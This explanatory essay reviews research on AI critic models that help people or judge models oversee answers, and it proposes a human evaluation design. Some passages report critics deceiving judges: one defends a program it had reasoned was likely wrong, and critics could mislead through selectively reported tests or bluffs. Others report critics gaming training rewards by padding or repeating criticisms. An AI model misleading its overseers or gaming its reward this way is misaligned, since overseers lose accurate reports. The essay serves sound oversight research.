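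In the transcript, the critic agreed with the faulty program, although the summary credits it with supplying the lower limit. It told the judge that all its tests had passed, including n = 2 and s = 2, which is an impossible request. In the reasoning printed with its speech, it then worked out the correct limit of 2n − 1 and noted that the program might be wrong. It kept defending the program because it had been instructed to present its position as correct.

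The judge noticed that the critic's test of n = 2 and s = 2 was mistaken, and this may have led it to the failing input. The critic's verdict was false, but the critic had also written down a specific test, and a reader could see from the test that something was wrong. If the critic had written only "I found no bugs", the judge would have had no test to check.

The other problem concerned a circle of radius n on a grid. The program had to print the smallest number of grid points that someone must block to separate the inside from the outside. It rounded n up to a power of two and multiplied by four, which gives the right answers for the three examples in the problem statement. For n = 4, however, it prints 16 when the correct answer is 20. The critic correctly rejected the program, but the judge overruled the critic with 99 per cent confidence.

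The judge was right to reject the critic's claim that the program fails for n = 0. The critic misread the code as simply multiplying n by four, which would give 0, but the program in the transcript has a line that handles this case and prints the correct answer, 1. According to the summary, the critic was right and the judge only imagined that line, which is incorrect.

The judge's mistake was to stop there. It made a table of test inputs and gave 64 as the expected answer for n = 10. The problem statement gives no answer for that input, and 64 is what the program's own formula produces. The correct answer is 56. The judge would have reached the right verdict if it had counted the points itself or simply trusted the critic. Checking the critic's reasons led it to the wrong verdict because those reasons were false. When a reader checks a critique, the critic has to be right about why an answer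 is wrong, as well as about whether it is wrong.

In the study, between 15 and 33 per cent of critics' objections to programs were aimed at correct ones, compared with 3 and 8 per cent for the two critics on logic puzzles. Elasky and colleagues think this is because a false account of what a program does can look plausible to anyone who isn't running it, while a false rule for a puzzle visibly conflicts with the examples. If so, being able to check a claim in principle gives readers little protection unless checking it is also easy.

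### People with evidence and time

*In Search of Verifiability* proposes the theory that explanations improve people's decisions only when they help people verify a recommendation. A Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), supports this theory. Participants used an AI assistant to help them judge whether statements by an AI system were true. The assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own label, explanation and confidence. When it showed only search results and evidence, they trusted it more appropriately.

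A reader has to take a label or a confidence score on trust, but can read a source and compare it with the statement. The explanations could in principle have helped people check, but in this combination they did not prevent over-reliance.

A critic's verdict and confidence can help a busy overseer decide where to look, but they may also discourage the overseer from looking. One way around this is to use the confidence without showing it. Jain and colleagues found that combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. A manager could use such scores to decide which answers need a human check, and give the checker only the evidence.

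Evidence doesn't guarantee a good check, however. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated how likely each of two answers was to be right, then read an answer by GPT-4, a model from 2023. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

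Participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the list and 73 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants therefore spent about sixteen hours each on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

After the research, people were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. When they found nothing against an answer, many treated that as support for it. One participant who had found nothing to dispute a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

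Finding nothing wrong with an answer is weak evidence that it is right, and how weak depends on how often the search would expose a wrong answer. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research exposes 30 per cent of wrong answers and never casts doubt on right ones. Someone who finds nothing should become 81 per cent confident in the answer, while someone who finds a contradiction should drop to zero. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75 to 57 per cent. In the experiment it rose, so people were probably reading too much into finding nothing or into details that fitted the answer.

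GPT-4's list failed to help partly because many of its research questions were poor tests. For the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39 per cent of the questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth. A person could confirm every item on the list and learn nothing about whether the answer was right. The same can happen with a critique full of checkable claims. Checking a claim helps the reader judge an answer only if the result would probably be different for a right answer than for a wrong one.

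Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using stronger methods such as multi-turn debate, might do better. Their participants had a list of questions but no critic arguing that the answer was wrong, so the experiment is evidence about how people check, not about critiques.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential result by Bowman and colleagues, who had found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model did alone. On general knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. This raises the joint score even if nobody catches the model's errors. The pattern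 did not appear on questions about long stories, which people could not answer from their own knowledge.

### True claims that mislead

A reader who properly checks every claim in a critique can still come away with a false belief, because the critic chose which claims to make.

Suppose a program fails on 10 per cent of inputs. A critic runs it on 50 inputs and reports only five, on all of which it worked. The reader repeats those five tests and all pass. Five inputs picked at random would have had a 41 per cent chance of including at least one failure, but the critic's selection has no chance of including one. The critic's report is accurate, yet checking it makes the reader more confident in a faulty program. This is the prosecutor's method from the economic model described earlier, except that here the critic can also suppress results.

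A critic that objects has less room to mislead through selective reporting when the standard is strict. If a program must work on every permitted input, one real failure is enough to reject it, however the critic found that failure. But people hold few kinds of work to that standard. A critic of a report with forty sources can list three that the report misquotes. The overseer confirms the errors and rejects the report, although it quotes the other thirty-seven accurately and its conclusion doesn't depend on the three. To judge fairly, the overseer would also need to know how many sources the critic examined and how much the errors matter, and confirming the errors doesn't show either.

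The test may also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming problems. One test required a program to save three files under the same name in the same folder, which no file system allows. If a critic reports that a program fails this test, the claim is true and anyone can reproduce the failure, but the program may still be good.

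A critic can demonstrate a bug in code with one failing input, but it has no equally short way to show that a study overlooked an alternative cause, that a plan depends on an unrealistic assumption, or that a summary gives the wrong impression even though every sentence is accurate. It can name such a fault, but only a reader who knows the field can tell whether the fault is serious.

Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could help with this kind of work by breaking one vague judgement into smaller claims that a judge can assess more reliably. They have not tested this, and every problem in their experiments had an answer that a program or an answer key could check. In research and planning, where people most need a critic, readers may have to take many objections on trust.

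## How can a critic be trained and tested for human use?

A person who checks a critique needs its reasons to be true, but two of the safeguards described so far don't reward true reasons. Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic's verdict separately, and Kenton and colleagues limited the critic's word count. A short critique with a correct verdict and an invented fault satisfies both safeguards. Other researchers have tried to reward the critic for the reasons themselves, or for how much they help a person.

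### Paying only for confirmed faults

The most direct way to discourage invented faults is to check each fault before rewarding the critic for it. *RLAC* (2025) describes a game between a generator, which writes a text or a program, and a critic, which names one thing that is probably wrong with it. An external validator then checks the critic's claim. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the fault is real and 0 if it isn't, and the generator gets the opposite.

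The method rests on a simple observation. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a meets requirement c and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if it meets every requirement, so

correct(a) = the smallest value of R(a, c) over all requirements c

A perfect critic would always pick a requirement that the answer fails, if there is one, so checking that one requirement would show whether the answer is correct. Real critics only approximate this.

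In one experiment, Qwen3 models from 2025 wrote short biographies. The critic had to identify a sentence by number, state a false claim from it in at most eight words, and give a brief reason. The validator first checked that the sentence made the claim, then looked the claim up in Wikipedia. The first check blocks invented quotations like those that fooled the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

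The share of correct facts in the larger model's eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3 to 88.9 per cent. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7 per cent and needed 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the first method. In a second experiment, the critic proposed inputs on which a program might fail, and the validator compared the program's output with that of a reference solution. The average of nine programming scores rose from 55.1 to 56.6.

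These results are for the generator. The critic did much worse, even though it earned reward only for finding real faults. By the end of training, about 60 per cent of the facts it challenged in the biographies were correct, and only about 39 per cent of its test inputs exposed a real error, so a person who believed it would be wrong more often than right. The critic probably did badly because its instructions required it to name a fault every time, even as the generator made fewer mistakes.

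There are two fairly simple repairs. A developer could keep the validator running after training and show people only the faults it confirms. The developer could also let the critic report nothing, with a reward of 1 for a real fault, −k for a false one and 0 for no report. If the critic gives a fault a probability p of being real, its expected reward for reporting it is p − k(1 − p), so it does best to report the fault only when p is above k / (1 + k), which is 75 per cent when k = 3. *RLAC* reports no test of either change.

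The method depends on an accurate validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's answers with random ones, the smaller model's share of correct facts fell from 61.9 per cent to 60.7 per cent. The researchers expect the method to work for stories and scientific writing too, but they name no validator for either. The validator also checks only the claim, so the critic's stated reason can be false, and the critic earns as much for a wrong middle name as for an invented criminal conviction.

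### Matching human critiques

Critiques written by people offer another standard for faults that no program can test. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, studied models that read two responses, write a critique and choose the better one. Developers usually reward only the choice, so a model that guesses earns the reward half the time.

Such models often made the right choice for poor reasons. When two 2025 models chose correctly, 26 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques and 34 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did not match the human critique of the same responses. Mismatches were rare in mathematics, where it is hard to reach the right answer by accident.

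Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for similarity to a human critique. Another model extracts the points made in each critique and counts the matches, which gives three possible scores:

precision = matching points / all the critic's points

recall = matching points / all the human's points

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They compared how well these scores matched their own labels of 49 critiques as sound or flawed. Recall agreed with the labels most often, 94 per cent of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching. But recall failed as a training reward because the critic learned to write far too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its performance on benchmarks fell.

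For example, suppose a person makes three points about a response. One critic makes three points, two of which match the person's. Another makes fifteen, including all three of the person's. The first critic has 67 per cent precision and recall. The second has perfect recall but only 20 per cent precision, so its F1 score is lower, at 0.33 compared with 0.67.

The researchers switched to F1, calculated from the main points only. A right choice earned 1, plus a bonus if F1 was above 0.5, and a wrong choice earned 0. After longer training, the critic learned to exploit this reward too, by repeating the same criticism many times. The researchers then told the model that scored similarity to look for repetition. Evidently, a score can be accurate on the critiques a model normally writes but become inaccurate once the model is trained to increase that score.

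In runs of ordinary length, the bonus did raise a 7B model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 1.9 points based on the individual scores. But the benchmarks measure whether the model picks the better response, not whether it can tell a person what is wrong with a single answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, made the comparison more detailed. They used 12,000 human critiques to train a model that lists the key points a good critique of two given responses should contain. A second model marks each key point as matched (m), missing (u) or incorrect (e) in the critic's text, and the score is

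2m / (2m + u + 2e)

In tests with a 12B Gemma model, 17.1 per cent of the right choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8 per cent without this score in the reward. But on a different measure of agreement with human critiques, the full method scored only 19.4 out of 100. GPT-5.5 did the matching for both measures, so how good the critiques look depends heavily on what counts as a match.

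The formula also ignores everything in a critique except the listed key points. A critic that matches three of four key points and misses one scores 6/7, or about 0.86, and would still score 0.86 if it added ten invented complaints. There is no sign that this happened, since the critiques were about as long as those from other training methods. But Wang and colleagues' critic began repeating itself only after some time in training, and a longer run might lead this critic to pad its critiques too.

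A more basic problem is that a human critique contains only what somebody noticed, and an overseer most needs a critic for the faults people miss. Under Wang and colleagues' F1, a critic that finds a real fault the person overlooked gets a lower score, because the fault counts as an extra point. In Li and colleagues' version, the fault adds nothing to the score unless the model that lists key points includes it. Neither team tested the critiques on people. Li and colleagues measured how useful the critiques were by having two other models revise answers with them.

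### Measuring what people achieve

A developer could instead measure how well people perform with a critic's help and train the critic on the results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used this approach for a different kind of help in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*. GPT-4 wrote a program and then split it into small functions, each with a description, so that a person could find and fix the program's faults more easily.

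They called their measure assistive value:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aᵗ) dt

Here Aᵗ is the program after a person has worked on it for time t, eval is the share of unit tests it passes, and T is the time allowed. For example, a program might pass 40 per cent of its tests until someone fixes the bug, and all of them afterwards. If T is 60 minutes, a repair after 20 minutes gives 0.4 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 48, and a repair after 50 minutes gives 30. The measure therefore rewards help that makes a repair possible or quicker.

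To collect training data, the researchers had people repair programs that had been split in different ways and explain what had helped or hindered them. They put just five pairs of better and worse versions into GPT-4's prompt as examples. GPT-4 then criticised its first attempt at splitting a new program, wrote improved versions and picked the one it expected to help most.

Thirty programmers took part, and all 30 test programs were faulty. Experts fully repaired 56.7 per cent of the original programs and 90 per cent of the split versions. Less experienced programmers repaired 30 per cent of the originals and 63.3 per cent of the split versions, slightly above the experts' unaided result. With the split versions, they also needed 12 minutes instead of 40 to reach programs that passed 68 per cent of the tests. These are large effects, measured by the programmers' performance rather than their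 opinions of the help.

People who looked at two versions without repairing them picked the more helpful one 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1 per cent of the time after seeing the examples. The human result is a serious concern for any critic trained on people's ratings. CriticGPT's raters had the advantage of knowing about one real bug, but they too were rating critiques they had not needed to use.

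Training a critic to satisfy GPT-4's predictions would be cheaper than using people, but the critic's reader would again be a model. The critic might learn to exploit that model's mistakes, as Wang and colleagues' critic exploited recall.

The human work took 177 hours at $30 an hour, or about $5,300 in wages. That is affordable because five pairs of examples were enough, but reinforcement learning needs far more. If one person spent ten minutes on a single critique for each of the 18,820 problems that Xie and colleagues used, that would take about 3,100 hours and cost $94,000 at the same wage. Their method also compares several critiques of each program, which would multiply the cost.

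The experiment is also limited as a test of oversight because every program was faulty and participants had to repair it, so nobody could wrongly reject a sound one. Wen and colleagues also didn't test the subtle errors that people tend to overlook. To train a critic for overseers, a developer would have to reward it when a person correctly accepts or rejects an answer. This would be a human version of B-convince, and it would probably have the same drawbacks: the critic would learn slowly and get full reward for a successful bluff.

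### A separate critic for the overseer

If one reward can't serve both the solver and the overseer, a developer could train two critics. One would help the solver revise, and no person would read its text. The other would write for the overseer and be trained on correct verdicts and confirmed faults. No published experiment seems to have tested this proposal with human readers against a single critic.

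Apart from the question of persuasion, the overseer needs a new critique because the solver's critic reviews a first draft, while the overseer usually receives the revised answer. The original critique may describe errors that the revision removed, and it can't cover errors that the revision introduced.

Using one critic to help the solver and another to inform the overseer would keep the first critic's misleading text away from the overseer, but the overseer would still see that text's effects on the answer. If the first critic were rewarded for critique utility, it might teach the solver to sound more confident, and the overseer would then read the more confident answer. If both critics come from the same base model, the second may also miss errors that the first missed.

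A simpler version uses one critic and hides part of its output. The solver would get the whole critique, while the person would see where the fault is and the evidence for it, but not the advice on how to fix it. The closest evidence comes from fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, in which hiding the assistant's judgement and confidence prevented over-reliance. But the assistant gave no repair advice, so the experiments didn't test whether hiding it would help.

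Hiding the advice from human overseers also leaves the reward unchanged. Under a refinement reward, the critic could put everything useful into the advice and let the rest of the critique become vague. A developer might counter this by hiding the advice from the solver during training too, so that the critic is rewarded only if its description of the fault is enough for the solver to fix its answer. The solver's answers would probably improve less, and this approach is also untested.

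### A test before use

Whichever reward a developer chooses, people should judge answers with the critic's help before anyone relies on the critic. The test needs a mix of sound answers and flawed ones whose faults are known. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable material in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, including 382 correct and flawed solutions to difficult science questions. Experts wrote the flawed versions of these solutions. Because the data are public, the developer would have to make sure the critics had not trained on them.

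Three groups of people would judge the same answers. One would work alone, one would read critiques from the effect-trained critic, and one would read critiques from a critic trained on verdicts. Both critics should start from the same base model, since otherwise a difference between them could come from the model instead of the training. The critics should also judge the answers better than the participants do, because Elasky and colleagues found that a critic gives little help to a judge of equal ability.

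For each answer, the researchers would record whether the person accepted it, how confident they were and how long they took. They should count false acceptances and false rejections separately, and report confidence separately for correct and incorrect judgments. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that average confidence on mathematics questions rose from 2.19 to 3.63 when people had a larger model's answers and critiques to read. Accuracy also rose, but the average doesn't show whether people who were still wrong had become more confident too.

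People who reject a flawed answer should also have to identify the flaw, because someone who rejects a flawed program over an imaginary bug is right only by luck. Recchia and colleagues observe that earlier oversight studies mostly measured whether judges reached the right decision, and much less whether they had found the real problem.

The solver would then revise its answers using the same critiques. It should also revise them without any critique because, as Jin and colleagues point out, a revision can succeed for reasons unrelated to the feedback. Researchers could then calculate how strongly a critique's value to the solver correlates with its value to a person, which no one appears to have measured.

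Such a test is much cheaper than training on human decisions. Each group would need to judge about 290 sound answers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 20 to 30 per cent. If three groups each judged that many sound answers and as many flawed ones, they would make about 1,740 judgements. At ten minutes each, these would take 290 hours and cost $8,700 at the wage that Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid. The test would actually need somewhat more judgements, since several judgements by the same person are not independent.

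#### Wrong critiques

The test should include a set of wrong critiques that both critics' readers see. Each critic will also make its own mistakes, but different ones on different answers, which makes the two groups of readers hard to compare. The shared set would show how well each group resists wrong critiques after getting used to its critic. The programming part of *FindTheFlaws* contains arguments about whether a program is correct, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the arguments. Some of the arguments reach the wrong verdict. Others reach the right verdict but name the wrong error, and those would reveal which readers follow a verdict without checking the reason.

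The test could also detect persuasion as defined earlier. Suppose that before a critic is trained, readers accept 60 per cent of its true objections and 30 per cent of its false ones, and that afterwards they accept 80 and 50 per cent. Both rates have risen by 20 percentage points, so the critic has become more convincing by the same amount whether or not it is right. If only the rate for true objections had risen, readers would be better at telling true objections from false ones.

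#### Passing on revision and failing on oversight

In this hypothetical example, the test contains 100 flawed and 100 sound answers. The effect-trained critic objects to all the flawed answers and 80 sound ones. The verdict-trained critic objects to 80 flawed answers and 20 sound ones.

People working alone accept 40 of the flawed answers and reject 10 of the sound ones. When a critic objects to an answer they would have accepted, they change their minds three-quarters of the time if the objection is true and half the time if it is false, which is close to the rates in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies. They never change their minds when a critic approves an answer.

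The solver revises an answer only if the critic marks it as wrong. It corrects 50 per cent of the flawed answers with the effect-trained critic's critiques and 40 per cent with the other critic's. With either critic, it spoils 5 per cent of the correct answers that the critic marks as wrong. Without a critique, it corrects 15 answers and spoils 2.

| | No critic | Effect-trained critic | Verdict-trained critic |
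|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers after revision, of 200 | 113 | 146 | 131 |
| Flawed answers people accept, of 100 | 40 | 10 | 16 |
| Sound answers people reject, of 100 | 10 | 46 | 19 |
| Correct human judgements, of 200 | 150 | 144 | 165 |

The effect-trained critic is clearly the best for revision, but people judge the answers less accurately with its help than without any critic. It would have ranked first for human use too if the test had included only flawed answers, because people wrongly accepted 10 answers with it and 16 with the other critic.

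The result also depends on how many answers are flawed in real use. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, people judge 870 correctly on their own, 576 with the effect-trained critic and 813 with the verdict-trained critic. Even the better critic seems to make people less accurate in this case, because it raises false alarms about so many sound answers.

But accepting a flawed answer may be much worse than rejecting a sound one. If it is weighted ten times as heavily, the weighted error total is 490 without a critic, 514 with the effect-trained critic and 331 with the verdict-trained one. The developer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error before using the test to judge whether a critic is good enough to use.
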